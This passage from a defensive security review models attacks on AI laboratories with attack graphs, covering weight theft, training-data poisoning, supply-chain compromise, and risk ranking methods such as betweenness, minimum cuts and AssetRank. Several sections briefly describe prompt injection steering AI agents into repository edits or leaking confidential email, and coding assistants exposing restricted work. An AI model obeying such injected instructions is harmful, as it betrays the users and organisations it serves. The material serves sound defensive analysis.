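One of the original MulVAL rules comes close, but it gives the wrong result for training data. Under that rule, an attacker who can change a user's files can gain the user's privileges, because the user might run a program that the attacker has altered. The rule doesn't distinguish programs from other files, so applying it to a file of training text would give the attacker control of the account that owns the file. Changing plain text normally doesn't give an attacker that control, but it can affect the model, which the rule omits. The graph would therefore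 show an access link where the pipeline has a data-flow link.

### What frontier training would add

The poisoning rule fits a service that retrains its model often, like Bitton and colleagues' demonstration service, which retrained every hour. It fits the pre-training of a large language model less well. If poisoned text enters the dataset before a months-long training run, it affects the model without any retraining, so an analyst who applied the ninth precondition literally would miss the attack. The eighth hardly applies either, because the correct answer in pre-training is the next token of the text, and whoever writes the text also writes the answer. A saboteur who only wants a worse model doesn't need the tenth. An analyst would have to write a new version of the rule for each case, and each version would add another route to the same OR node.

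The extension has some other gaps, which an analyst of a frontier laboratory would need to fill:

None of the extension's 15 assets is a person. MulVAL itself can record who has which account and treat a particular employee as malicious. But the published rules don't cover an engineer who approves a bad change by mistake, or a requirement that two people approve a sensitive operation. The two-person requirement would be simple to add as an AND node that needs both approvals.

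**Shared clusters.** The extension describes computing clusters, including how data and jobs pass from the machine that receives them to the machines that process them. The published rules don't include a way for one job on a cluster to attack another. This matters for a cluster like the K2 Team's, which also serves unrelated workloads. An analyst would need facts about which jobs share a machine and what keeps them apart.

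**Synthetic data.** The fact for a data job lists its input, its output and the machines involved, but has no place for a model that generates the output. The graph therefore can't show that tampering with a model that generates synthetic text may affect a model trained on that text. The second model may generate training data for a third, so the effect could carry over several generations. This is a large omission for a developer like the K2 Team, which trains on a lot of synthetic text.

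**AI agents with credentials.** An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. If an agent reads web pages and can edit the code repository, someone who controls one of those pages may be able to steer the agent into making an edit. The attacker then gains some of the agent's access through a data-flow link from the page to the agent, a step the 2021 rules don't include.

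### Newer tools

Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli (2025) have since written rules for some of these cases in *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs*, which extends MulVAL to the chain of packages, build servers and signing keys used to produce software. Under their rules, a malicious program that runs on a host compromises the host, every build environment on it, the build steps that run there, and whatever those steps produce. Separate build environments on one host count as isolated unless a malicious program in one of them can exploit a flaw to escape. An adapted version of this rule could describe jobs that share a training cluster.

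Under the rules, if an attacker compromises a host that stores a signing key, the program also treats everything signed with that key as malicious. This would matter a great deal for the weight enclaves in the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, because the enclaves accept only signed code.

Soeiro and colleagues tried their extension on the 2023 attack on the telephone-software company 3CX. The attackers planted a backdoor in another company's trading program. A 3CX employee installed that program on a personal computer, and the attackers used the employee's connection to get into the 3CX network and then its build environment. Customers received altered software with a valid 3CX signature. Deriving the whole path required both MulVAL's original rules and the new ones, because the path alternates between break-ins and tampered software.

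In the published test, the tool reconstructed a known attack. The paper supplies 20 more scenarios but doesn't measure how often the tool would find an attack that nobody had described to it. On invented networks, the tool took 53 seconds to analyze 3,000 hosts with 39,000 pieces of software, and 4 hours and 46 minutes to analyze 15,000 hosts with 195,000 pieces. The longer run is slow for a check after every change but acceptable overnight. The larger practical problem may be that the analyst has to declare which software was present on each host and build environment.

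*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) added facts about which language model each AI agent uses, what tools it has, which other agents it passes messages to, and which protections are missing. Its rules cover prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. The researchers tested the rules on a trip planner with three agents and on an email assistant, both using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They first attacked both applications, and the program then produced graphs of those attacks, including one in which the email assistant leaked confidential messages.

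Gandhi and colleagues conclude that their tool captured every attack they had demonstrated. But they had written rules for those same attacks, so the result shows that the language can express them, not that the tool can find new ones. The email rules also look too narrow. They derive the leak only if the agent that takes the user's request has no input filter, although the attacker's instructions arrive in an email. Adding that filter would remove the path from the graph but might well leave the real path open. The researchers leave tests on larger systems to future work.

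Writing rules by hand is slow, and *GRAPHENE* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a program meant to automate part of the work. The program uses a language-processing method to extract from each flaw's published description what an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and what the attacker gains. It then draws an arrow between two flaws if the gain from one is close enough in meaning to the requirement of the other. This could keep a graph up to date as people report new flaws. But it replaces a logical test with a judgement of similarity, so two descriptions might match even though the first flaw doesn't give the attacker quite what the second requires.

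All of these tools need a list of known weaknesses, and few have been recorded for AI systems. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard database for language models, so they started one with 44 records drawn from three papers and their own attacks. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities on the AI Vulnerability Database's website, all from 2022 and 2023. By comparison, when Ou and colleagues presented MulVAL in 2005, their scanner could use 202 accepted definitions of flaws for Red Hat Linux alone.

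## How likely a path is and how much risk it carries

An attack graph may show forty routes to the model weights, so a laboratory has to decide which to close first. The usual approach is to estimate how likely an attacker is to get through each route and how much harm would follow, then multiply the two.

### Impact times likelihood

Bitton and colleagues define the risk at a node *a* of an attack graph as

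Risk(a) = Iₐ × LH(a)

where Iₐ is the impact, the harm that follows if an attacker compromises the asset at that node, and LH(a) is the likelihood that the attacker gets there. Suppose that losing the weights would cost the owner of the small pipeline $100 million, and that a thief has a 13.4% chance of stealing them (the figure that the example's invented numbers produce). The risk is then $13.4 million.

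Unger and colleagues reviewed 33 graphical methods and found none that represented the consequences of an attack. Such methods can find the easiest route, but that route may lead to something that hardly matters.

This likelihood is for a single attempt. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post that uses cyberattacks as its running example, also includes how often someone starts the attack, so risk depends on frequency, probability and harm. If ten thieves a year each had an independent 13.4% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.866¹⁰, or about 76%. Multiplying the expected loss of $13.4 million by ten would give $134 million, which is more than the owner has to lose if the weights can lose their secrecy only once.

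### Combining the steps

At an AND node, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR node, the analyst adds them and then subtracts the chance that both ways in work, because the addition has counted that case twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With more than two ways in, the analyst uses the inclusion-exclusion principle, subtracting the overlap of every pair, adding back the overlap of every three, and so on.

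A thief in the small pipeline has two paths to the weight store:

- Through the laptop: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096
- Through the third-party package: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048

Their sum, 0.144, is too high because sometimes both paths work. Subtracting 0.096 × 0.048 gives 0.139, which is still too high. The paths share their last two steps, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and multiplying the two totals counts those shared steps twice. Combining the paths where they meet corrects this. The thief reaches the build server with probability 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, and the weight store with probability 0.28 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.134.

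The saboteur's case is harder, because two of the routes separate at the laptop and meet again only at the goal. The chance of reaching the training cluster is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168, and the chance of poisoning the model through the data store is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08. If these were independent, the total would be 0.235. But a saboteur who fails to take the laptop loses the data route and the better of the two routes to the cluster, so the analyst has to treat the two cases separately:

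- With the laptop (probability 0.4), the saboteur reaches the build server with probability 0.55 and the cluster with probability 0.33. Poisoning works with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one works is 0.33 + 0.2 − 0.066 = 0.464.
- Without the laptop (probability 0.6), only the package remains, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06.

The total is 0.4 × 0.464 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.222.

Bitton and colleagues' rule calculates each node's likelihood from those of the nodes leading into it, and multiplies them to get the chance that an attacker reaches those nodes together. It would therefore give 0.235 here, about 6% too high. At an AND node, multiplying gives a result that is too low, and the error can be larger. If an attack required both the build server and the data store, multiplying their chances would give 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056. The true figure is 0.11, because an attacker who holds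 the laptop is well placed to get both.

Their procedure also handles a node only after it has handled every node that leads into it. If the laptop leads to the server and the server leads back to the laptop, the procedure can't handle either one, so the analyst must first remove the loop. Simulation avoids both problems. In each trial, a program determines once whether each step works, then checks whether any path to the goal remains open. The share of trials with an open path estimates the probability, however many steps the paths share.

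Unger and colleagues instead combine steps by rating the resources and knowledge each one demands. They add up these demands at an AND node (up to a cap) and keep only the easiest option at an OR node. In their example, an attacker guessing an administrator's password must obtain the password file and find a guessable password in it. These steps score 4 and 5 on a five-point feasibility scale, but the combination scores only 2 because together they demand so much knowledge. Unger and colleagues call the result "attack feasibility" rather than "probability" because nobody can calculate it as a statistic.

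If the analyst kept only the best option in the small pipeline, the thief's chance of success would be 0.096. That figure is right for a thief who can try only one path, whereas 0.134 assumes that the thief tries both. The choice also affects which repairs look useful, because under the best-option rule, securing the package appears to achieve nothing as long as the laptop route stays open.

### A demonstration with eight components

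Bitton and colleagues tried their formula on an invented company network with eight components: a web server, a prediction service that runs the model, a training server, a model repository, a feature store (a database of prepared training data), a client application and two firewalls. They considered only two kinds of attack to keep the graph readable, and MulVAL found one path for each.

An attacker can take the shorter path without breaking in, by posing as a customer, sending inputs to the prediction service, and using the answers to search for an input the model gets wrong. On the longer path, the attacker exploits a flaw in the web server, which the inner firewall allows to connect to the feature store. A flaw in the feature store then lets the attacker alter the training data, and the next hourly retraining produces a poisoned model.

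| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the deployed model | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poison the training data | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with the query attack first. Poisoning would do more harm, but the attacker has to get more steps right.

However, their preprint is inconsistent about one of these numbers. In the demonstration, the poisoning attack has low performance and a likelihood of 0.35, but the printed equation assigns 0.35 to high-performance attacks and 0.71 to low-performance ones. With 0.71, the poisoning path scores 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.203, against 0.201 for the query path, so the ranking of the two paths depends on which value is correct.

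The demonstration is probably right and the equation wrong, because it would make no sense for the least effective attacks to be the most likely to succeed. The equation looks like a copying error, since it has the same three values in the same order as the one for software flaws, where low complexity sensibly gets the highest likelihood. A reader who programmed the equation as printed would get a tie, and nothing in the output would look odd.

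The impact values matter just as much. The poisoning path's impact is set at twice that of the query attack. Even with 0.35, the poisoning path would rank first if its impact were a little over four times as high as the query attack's. The demonstration gives tampering an impact of 0.33 and adds another 0.33 if the attack also denies service, although the security experts whom Bitton and colleagues consulted judged denial of service less severe than tampering. A company whose poisoned model served every customer might well consider the damage more than four times that of a few misread inputs. The ranking depends on these judgements at least as much as on the graph's shape.

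### Vulnerability scores

The likelihoods for the two software flaws come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is used to grade the severity of flaws. Version 2 includes a grade for how complicated a flaw is to exploit, with a value of 0.71 for low complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. Bitton and colleagues use these values as probabilities and leave out the grades for network access and logins because other nodes in the graph already represent those.

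CVSS grades can help compare two known flaws because, other things being equal, an attacker will find the low-complexity one easier to exploit. They are much less reliable as probabilities. The paper offers no evidence that attackers succeed against 71% of low-complexity flaws, and the actual success rate would also depend on who is attacking and how long they keep trying.

Another problem is that the easiest flaw scores only about twice as high as the hardest, so the number of flaws on a path can easily outweigh their difficulty. Three easy flaws in a row score 0.71³ = 0.36, almost the same as a single hard one, though many attackers would surely prefer the three easy flaws.

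Steps that don't exploit a software flaw have a likelihood of 1 under this scheme. Using an engineer's saved key doesn't exploit one, so the step from the laptop to the build server would count as certain. Much of the small pipeline consists of such steps, and an analyst would have to get their likelihoods from another source.

### Expert ranking

No equivalent of CVSS existed for attacks on machine learning, so Bitton and colleagues built one from the opinions of eight experts. Each expert compared features of attacks in pairs on a questionnaire. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records, and by how much. The experts answered on a nine-level scale, and the researchers used a standard procedure, the analytic hierarchy process, to turn the answers into weights.

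When an expert's answers were too inconsistent, the researchers asked for revisions. Agreement between the experts was strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered the deployed model's file the hardest for an attacker to access. Attacks that need only ordinary queries scored as the most severe, while poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to write to the training set.

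A ranking like this can help an analyst decide which features of an attack to focus on, and it makes the experts' reasoning easy to inspect. But eight experts could agree and still be wrong, and their answers reflect the systems they had in mind. Writing to the training set is hard if the data sit in a company database behind two firewalls but much easier if the developer collects web pages, so the low score for poisoning shouldn't be applied to language model pre-training.

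### RAND's attackers and attack vectors

Neither source asks who the attacker is. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* does, and sorts operations against a laboratory into five classes:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
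| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with sensitive access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND defines an attack vector as one technique that brings a thief closer to the weights. It lists 38 of them in nine categories, from unpatched software to military takeover. The researchers included a technique if they found real-world use of it or if experts vouched for it. They interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of leading AI companies, and scored how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so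 5 means more than 80%.

| Attack vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access already gained | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising code the organisation builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
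| Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Putting these scores on the arrows of a graph gives only a rough estimate of how likely a path is. On the laptop path in the small pipeline, a lone professional would need social engineering (scored 4), exposed credentials (3), expanded access (3) and exposed credentials again (3). Multiplying the lower ends of the scores' probability ranges gives a 4% chance of completing the path, and multiplying the upper ends gives 17%. For a top-priority state operation, the range is 41% to 100%.

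These ranges are wide, and they also rest on a misuse of the scores. RAND's experts estimated whether an attacker could carry out a technique in a real operation, including any other attacks it requires. The score for expanding access therefore already includes the difficulty of getting in, so multiplying it by the score for getting in counts that difficulty twice and makes the resulting probability too low. But RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with only widely available protections, so the probability may be too high for a laboratory with better ones, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

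RAND used the scores mainly as a threshold. It matched each class of attacker with a security level, and assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. An analyst can similarly choose a class of attacker, delete the arrows that score 1 from a graph, and see which paths remain. In the small pipeline, this would remove an amateur's route through the third-party package but leave the one through the laptop. However, an attack that scores 1 can still succeed. If a hundred amateurs each had a 5% chance and acted independently, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

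The scores are also least certain for the strongest attackers. The experts agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about state agencies, and more about ordinary hacking than about supply chains, physical access or spying. If its estimates are wrong, RAND expects them to be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and most of their attacks never become public.

### Why independence fails for a capable attacker

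The calculations on the small pipeline assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. But the same people attempt every step on a path, and a team good enough to pass the first is probably good at the rest.

Suppose that half of the thieves who attack the small pipeline are much more capable than the other half, but that the average chance at each step stays the same:

| Step on the laptop path | Average | Less capable half | More capable half |
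|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the laptop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Laptop to build server | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Build server to cluster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cluster to weight store | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.096 | 0.002 | 0.567 |

The true chance for a thief drawn at random is the average of 0.002 and 0.567, or 0.284. Multiplying the averages in the table gives only 0.096, about a third of that, even though each average is correct. Anyone who has reached the cluster is almost certainly from the more capable half and will get through the last step.

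Correlation has the opposite effect at an OR node. If the thieves who can take over a package are the same ones who can get in through the laptop, the package route adds less risk than the formula gives. If the package route works only when the laptop route does, the chance of reaching the build server is 0.2 instead of 0.28. An analyst who assumes independence may therefore overestimate the risk from many alternative routes and underestimate the risk from a route with many steps.

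RAND's description of state agencies gives reasons to expect this correlation. These agencies build up tools and access over years and reuse them, so one more attack costs far less than developing the capability. A stock of unknown software flaws could help them attack the laptop, the server and the cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a real campaign typically chains several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. A team that fails at one step can try another technique, whereas an arrow with a single probability allows only one try.

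Defenders can create correlation too. If an alarm on the laptop leads the company to replace all its keys, the later steps fail together.

The simplest improvement is to do the calculation separately for each class of attacker and average the results only at the end. Assuming that steps are independent is a less serious error when the attackers have similar ability. Another option is a Bayesian attack graph, which Unger and colleagues trace to work by Liu and Man in 2005. It lets the chance of a step depend on what has already happened, but few organisations have the data to supply all the conditional probabilities it needs.

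### Attackers with AI help

RAND published its scores in 2024 as estimates of feasibility at the time. It marked seven attack vectors, including social engineering, password cracking and attacks on machine-learning software, as likely to change quickly if they changed at all.

 The seven do not include finding unknown software flaws, which RAND scored at 2 for a lone professional and 4 for a crime syndicate.

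AI help can make an old estimate wrong even if the scores for each class stay the same. RAND defines each class of operation by what a certain number of skilled people could do in a certain time. If a lone professional with a good AI model can do what used to take ten professionals, that operation belongs in class 3, whatever its budget. The analyst should then use the class 3 scores, where the score for compromising the organisation's code is 4 instead of 2. More people can also mount class 3 operations, so attempts become more frequent.

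Small gains at each step multiply along a path, so AI can help attackers much more if they use it for every step than if they use it for only one. If AI raised the chance of every step on the laptop path by a fifth (from 0.4 to 0.48, from 0.5 to 0.6, and so on), the thief's chance of success would slightly more than double, from 0.096 to 0.199. If it helped only with the deceptive email, the chance would rise to 0.115.

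Anthropic has published evidence on this from misuse of its own models. It classified the activity of the accounts it studied using MITRE's ATT&CK framework, which groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad tactics. It counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics, which strongly suggests that AI helps with more than writing emails. But the count doesn't show how many actions worked, or how many would have worked without AI, so it can't supply the new probabilities.

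*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into ATT&CK steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do. The estimates depend on how well an AI model performs on benchmarks, so an analyst can update them when a stronger model appears. The link between a benchmark score and success in a real break-in still rests largely on expert judgement.

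A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* questions whether breaking attacks into steps helps, and guesses that cybersecurity experts would do better if they were just given a description of the AI model and asked for the median annual risk. This is plausible, since an expert who thinks about the whole attack may allow for correlations between steps that are missed when the steps' probabilities are simply multiplied. But a laboratory can't use a single figure for the whole attack to decide whether to secure the laptop or the build server. An analyst could ask for both kinds of estimate and treat a large gap between them as a sign that the steps are not independent.

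Some changes require an analyst to add arrows to the attack graph rather than update its probabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose experts met in May 2025, list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, including leakage through AI coding assistants. An assistant with broad access to a laboratory's code may reveal restricted work to a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. An analyst who only raised the probabilities in an older graph would miss that route, because the graph doesn't include the assistant.

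## Ranking components by their place in the graph

A laboratory applies security controls to individual components. If it stops saving keys on laptops or starts checking the packages it downloads, the change affects every path that uses that component. An analyst therefore has to use the paths in the graph to rank components. Several measures do this, and their rankings can differ because each captures a different property of a component.

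### Links and shortest paths

The crudest measure is a component's degree, the number of links it has. It counts the neighbours an attacker could come from or move to directly. In the small pipeline, the laptop and the build server have three links each, and the package, the cluster and the data store have two each. Degree can mislead badly, because a log server that receives messages from every machine may have thousands of links but give an attacker no way to reach other components, while a signing key with only two links may open a weight enclave.

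Betweenness looks further than the immediate neighbours. For a node v, it is

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where the sum covers every pair of other nodes s and t with a path from s to t, σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v. For example, the laptop is on the only shortest path from the attacker to the data store and to the trained model, which gives it 2. It is also on one of the two shortest paths from the attacker to each of the build server, the cluster and the weight store, which adds three halves.

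| Component | Links | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Build server | 3 | 6 |
| Training cluster | 2 | 4 |
| Engineer's laptop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Data store | 2 | 2 |
| Third-party package | 2 | 1.5 |

This measure treats travel between every pair of components as equally likely, but an outside attacker has one starting point and usually one goal, so the analyst can count only the shortest paths between those two. For theft, the build server and the cluster then score 1 (every shortest path uses them), the laptop and the package score ½, and the data store scores 0. This is more useful, but it still ranks the laptop and the package equally, even though the attacker is twice as likely to take over the laptop.

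### Cuts and choke points

A minimum cut is the smallest set of components whose removal leaves no path from the attacker to the goal. Its size is the minimum number of components the laboratory would have to secure completely to block every known path. If the minimum cut has only one member, that component is a choke point, and every known path to the goal passes through it.

The build server and the training cluster are each a choke point for theft, but tampering has no choke point. Securing both the build server and the data store would stop the saboteur, as would securing both the laptop and the package, but securing any one component would not. This follows from Menger's theorem in graph theory. When there is no direct link from start to goal, the size of the smallest cut equals the largest number of paths that have no component in common. The saboteur has two such paths, one through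 the package, build server and cluster, and the other through the laptop and data store, so one defence can't block both.

A program can quickly find a minimum cut in a plain graph, even a very large one. The result also has the advantage of not depending on probability estimates, which are rough. However, a minimum cut doesn't rank the components in it, so a laboratory that can't afford to secure them all can't use the cut to decide which to secure first.

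### The removal test

The removal test measures how much a laboratory would gain by making one component impossible to compromise. Let R be the risk of a stated harm, and let R₋ᵥ be the risk recalculated on the assumption that no attacker can control component v. The criticality of v is the difference:

C(v) = R − R₋ᵥ

*VulRG* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to rank software patches by how much each one reduces the whole system's risk score. The removal test gives an upper limit on what a real repair could achieve, because it treats the entire component as safe, while a patch removes only one flaw.

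In the small pipeline, the harm from each goal is fixed, so the analyst can calculate the attacker's chance of success first and multiply it by the harm afterwards. For example, securing the laptop leaves a thief only the package route, which has a 0.048 chance of success.

| Component secured | Theft: chance left | Theft: fall | Tampering: chance left | Tampering: fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | – | 0.222 | – |
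| Build server | 0 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.142 |
| Training cluster | 0 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.142 |
| Engineer's laptop | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.162 |
| Third-party package | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.176 | 0.046 |
| Data store | 0.134 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.054 |

The ranking changes because the two attackers' routes meet at different components. The thief's routes meet at the build server. The saboteur's data route and the better of the saboteur's two routes to the cluster both start at the laptop, so securing the laptop closes both and leaves only the route through the package.

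A laboratory concerned about both theft and tampering can combine the two columns by multiplying each fall by the harm that attack would do and adding the results. The build server's fall is 0.048 larger than the laptop's for theft and 0.020 smaller for tampering. If the two attacks are equally frequent, the build server should come first unless tampering would do more than 2.4 times as much harm as theft.

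The falls in each column don't add up to the baseline, so an analyst can't treat them as shares of the total. For theft they add up to about 0.39, almost three times the baseline risk, because securing the build server and securing the cluster both remove the same risk.

The effect of a partial repair is easy to estimate when only one step leads into a component. If a new sign-in system halved the chance that an outsider takes over the laptop, the chance of theft would fall by exactly half of 0.086, and the chance of tampering by half of 0.162. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent.

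The order for tampering also depends on poorly supported estimates. If the attacker's chance of taking over the package were above 0.267 instead of 0.2, securing the laptop would leave more risk than securing the build server, and the two would swap places. Scores as rough as RAND's couldn't determine the order. The zeros for theft hold whatever the probabilities are, because securing a choke point leaves no known route.

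The removal test can disagree sharply with betweenness, because betweenness counts steps and ignores how likely each one is to work, which matters more to an attacker. Suppose the engineer's laptop also had an old key that opened the training cluster directly, but worked only 1% of the time. Every shortest path from the attacker to the weight store would then go straight from the laptop to the cluster, so the build server's betweenness for theft would drop from 1 to 0. The thief's chance of success would hardly change, rising from 0.134 to 0.137, and securing the build server would still reduce it to 0.003. An analyst who relied on betweenness would put a component that carries almost all of the risk at the bottom of the list.

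### AssetRank

PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, gives a page a high rank if many pages link to it or if a few important ones do. *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs* (Sawilla and Ou, 2008) adapts it to the kind of graph that MulVAL produces. The resulting method, AssetRank, measures how heavily an attacker with certain goals depends on each privilege, flaw or network connection.

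The arrows in AssetRank run from each node to the things it depends on, so they point the opposite way from the attacker's movement. Value starts at the goals and flows along the arrows to whatever the attacker needs. The ranks are the solution of

λX = (DΔ + γPeᵀ)X

where:

- X is the list of ranks, scaled to sum to 1.
- D is a table of weights, in which the entry Dᵥᵤ is the share of node u's value that passes to node v.
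- Δ holds a damping factor for each node, between 0 and 1, which reduces the value the node passes on.
- P is the list of goal weights, which also sum to 1.
- γ sets how strongly those goal weights count.
- e is a column of ones.
- λ is a number that keeps the ranks on the same scale.

Because the ranks sum to 1, the formula for a single node v simplifies to λxᵥ = Σ Dᵥᵤδᵤxᵤ + γpᵥ, where δᵤ is node u's damping factor. A node gets value from every node that depends on it, plus some of its own if it is a goal. The program starts with a guess at X, applies the right-hand side, rescales the result to sum to 1, and repeats until the ranks settle. Each experiment needed at most 78 rounds and took less than a second.

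AssetRank departs from PageRank in how it handles AND nodes. An OR node splits its value among the nodes that could satisfy it, because the attacker needs only one of them. An AND node passes its full value (after damping) to every node it requires. Sawilla and Ou show this with a goal that needs two privileges. To gain one privilege, the attacker must exploit both flaw 1 and flaw 2. For the other, either flaw 3 or flaw 4 is enough. With a damping factor of 0.85 throughout, the ranks are:

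| Node | AssetRank |
|---|---|
| Goal | 0.1722 |
| Each privilege | 0.1680 |
| Flaw 1, flaw 2 | 0.1639 |
| Flaw 3, flaw 4 | 0.0820 |

Flaws 1 and 2 rank twice as high as the others. Sawilla and Ou justify this by pointing out that patching either one blocks the goal, as does patching flaws 3 and 4 together. This reasoning is sensible, but the removal test gives different results. If each flaw independently works half the time, the attacker's chance of success is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Patching flaw 1 reduces that to zero, while patching flaw 3 reduces it to 0.125, so patching flaw 1 lowers the chance by three times as much. If every flaw always worked, patching flaw 3 alone would not lower the attacker's chance at all, but flaw 3 would keep its rank of 0.0820.

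Two more settings bring in the difficulty of an attack. Each OR node divides its value according to how likely the options are to work, so an easier flaw gets a larger share. The likelihoods for flaws come from the maturity of the available exploit: 1% if nobody has proved one, 40% for a proof of concept, 80% for a working exploit and 99% for the highest grade. The damping factor allows for attacks that the graph leaves out, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password:

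δᵥ = (1 − s) + s·m

Here s is the chance of getting the privilege by a method outside the graph, and m is the likelihood of the best route inside it. If the outside method is easy and the inside route is hard, the node passes on little value, because the attacker may not need the inside route.

Sawilla and Ou ran three sets of tests, none of them on a working network.

In the smallest network, an attacker can reach a goal machine through either of two PCs. When one PC's flaw had a working exploit (0.8) and the other only a proof of concept (0.4), their ranks were 0.0579 and 0.0289. The highest-ranked item in that graph, at 0.160, is the fact that the attacker is on the internet. A laboratory can't change that, so somebody has to pick out the items in the ranking that the laboratory can change.

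The researchers then made both flaws certain to work, and assumed an 80% chance of compromising the first PC by other means and a 40% chance for the second. The first flaw's rank fell to 0.0310, below the second's at 0.0414. The direction makes sense, but the numbers don't match the stated settings. If the flaws always work, m and the damping factor are both 1, so the two flaws should tie. The printed ranks fit the formula if m is 0.5.

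The second test used a five-machine example network from Ingols and colleagues. Machines B, C and D are in one part of the network, where the attacker can reach them directly, and E and F are in another part behind a firewall. Only C and D can connect across the firewall, and only to E.

| Flaw on machine | Rank, all flaws equally hard | Rank, flaw on C made harder |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0323 | 0.0127 |
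| D | 0.0323 | 0.0453 |
| E | 0.0274 | 0.0303 |
| F | 0.0219 | 0.0229 |
| B | 0.0174 | 0.0188 |

B and D have the same flaw, so a severity score would rate them equally. AssetRank improves on this by ranking D well above B, because D leads across the firewall. D rises further when C becomes a difficult alternative.

AssetRank places E too low for a defender who wants to keep attackers out of the second part of the network, although Sawilla and Ou regard the whole ranking as matching intuition. Every attack on that part has to exploit the flaw on E, so patching it would stop them all, whereas patching only C or only D would leave the other open. The removal test would therefore put E above both. AssetRank probably favours C and D because an attacker on one can move to the other, so they collect value from each other as well as from E.

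For the largest test, the researchers adapted the layout of a real control-system network and added hypothetical flaws, which gave a graph with 129 nodes and 185 dependencies. AssetRank ranked two flaws highest, one on the public web server and one in the browser of an employee's workstation. A person who had studied the graph at length reached the same conclusion. This is encouraging, but one person's agreement is weak evidence that a ranking would reduce break-ins. *Googling Attack Graphs* (Sawilla and Ou, 2007), an earlier memorandum on the method, left tests on working networks for later.

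The removal test seems the better default for prioritising repairs, because it directly measures what a defender would gain. AssetRank is useful when the graph is too large to recalculate the risk for every node, or when the analyst wants to see which facts an attacker relies on most.

### Securing several components on a budget

A laboratory will normally secure more than one component, and the best set isn't always the highest-ranked components. The build server and the cluster tie for second in the ranking against tampering, but securing both leaves a risk of 0.080, the same as securing either one, because the data route stays open. Securing the build server and the data store instead closes every known route, even though the data store alone ranks fourth.

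The problem is harder when components cost different amounts to secure. Suppose that securing the laptop costs three units, the build server two and the data store one, and the laboratory has three units to spend. Securing the laptop, the highest-ranked component, would use the whole budget and leave a risk of 0.060. Securing the other two would also cost three units but would reduce the risk to zero.

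Trying every possible set would find the best one, but with 50 components and enough money for ten, there are about 10.3 billion sets, each of which needs its own risk calculation. Sawilla (2011), in *Ranks and Partial Cuts in Forward Hypergraphs*, shows that the general problem of choosing nodes to remove from an AND/OR graph within a budget is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the graph, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Sawilla wrote one program that finds the best set and another that searches the most promising options first and may return a slightly worse set.

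Even without a budget, finding the smallest set of attack steps to block can be equally hard. *Topology-Aware Vulnerability Prioritization on Automated Attack Graphs from Infrastructure-as-Code* (2026) notes that Jha and colleagues proved this problem equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem. Here, each list contains the steps of one possible attack, and the task is to choose the fewest steps that include at least one from every list. The fast methods for finding a minimum cut don't work on graphs in which an attack needs several conditions at once.

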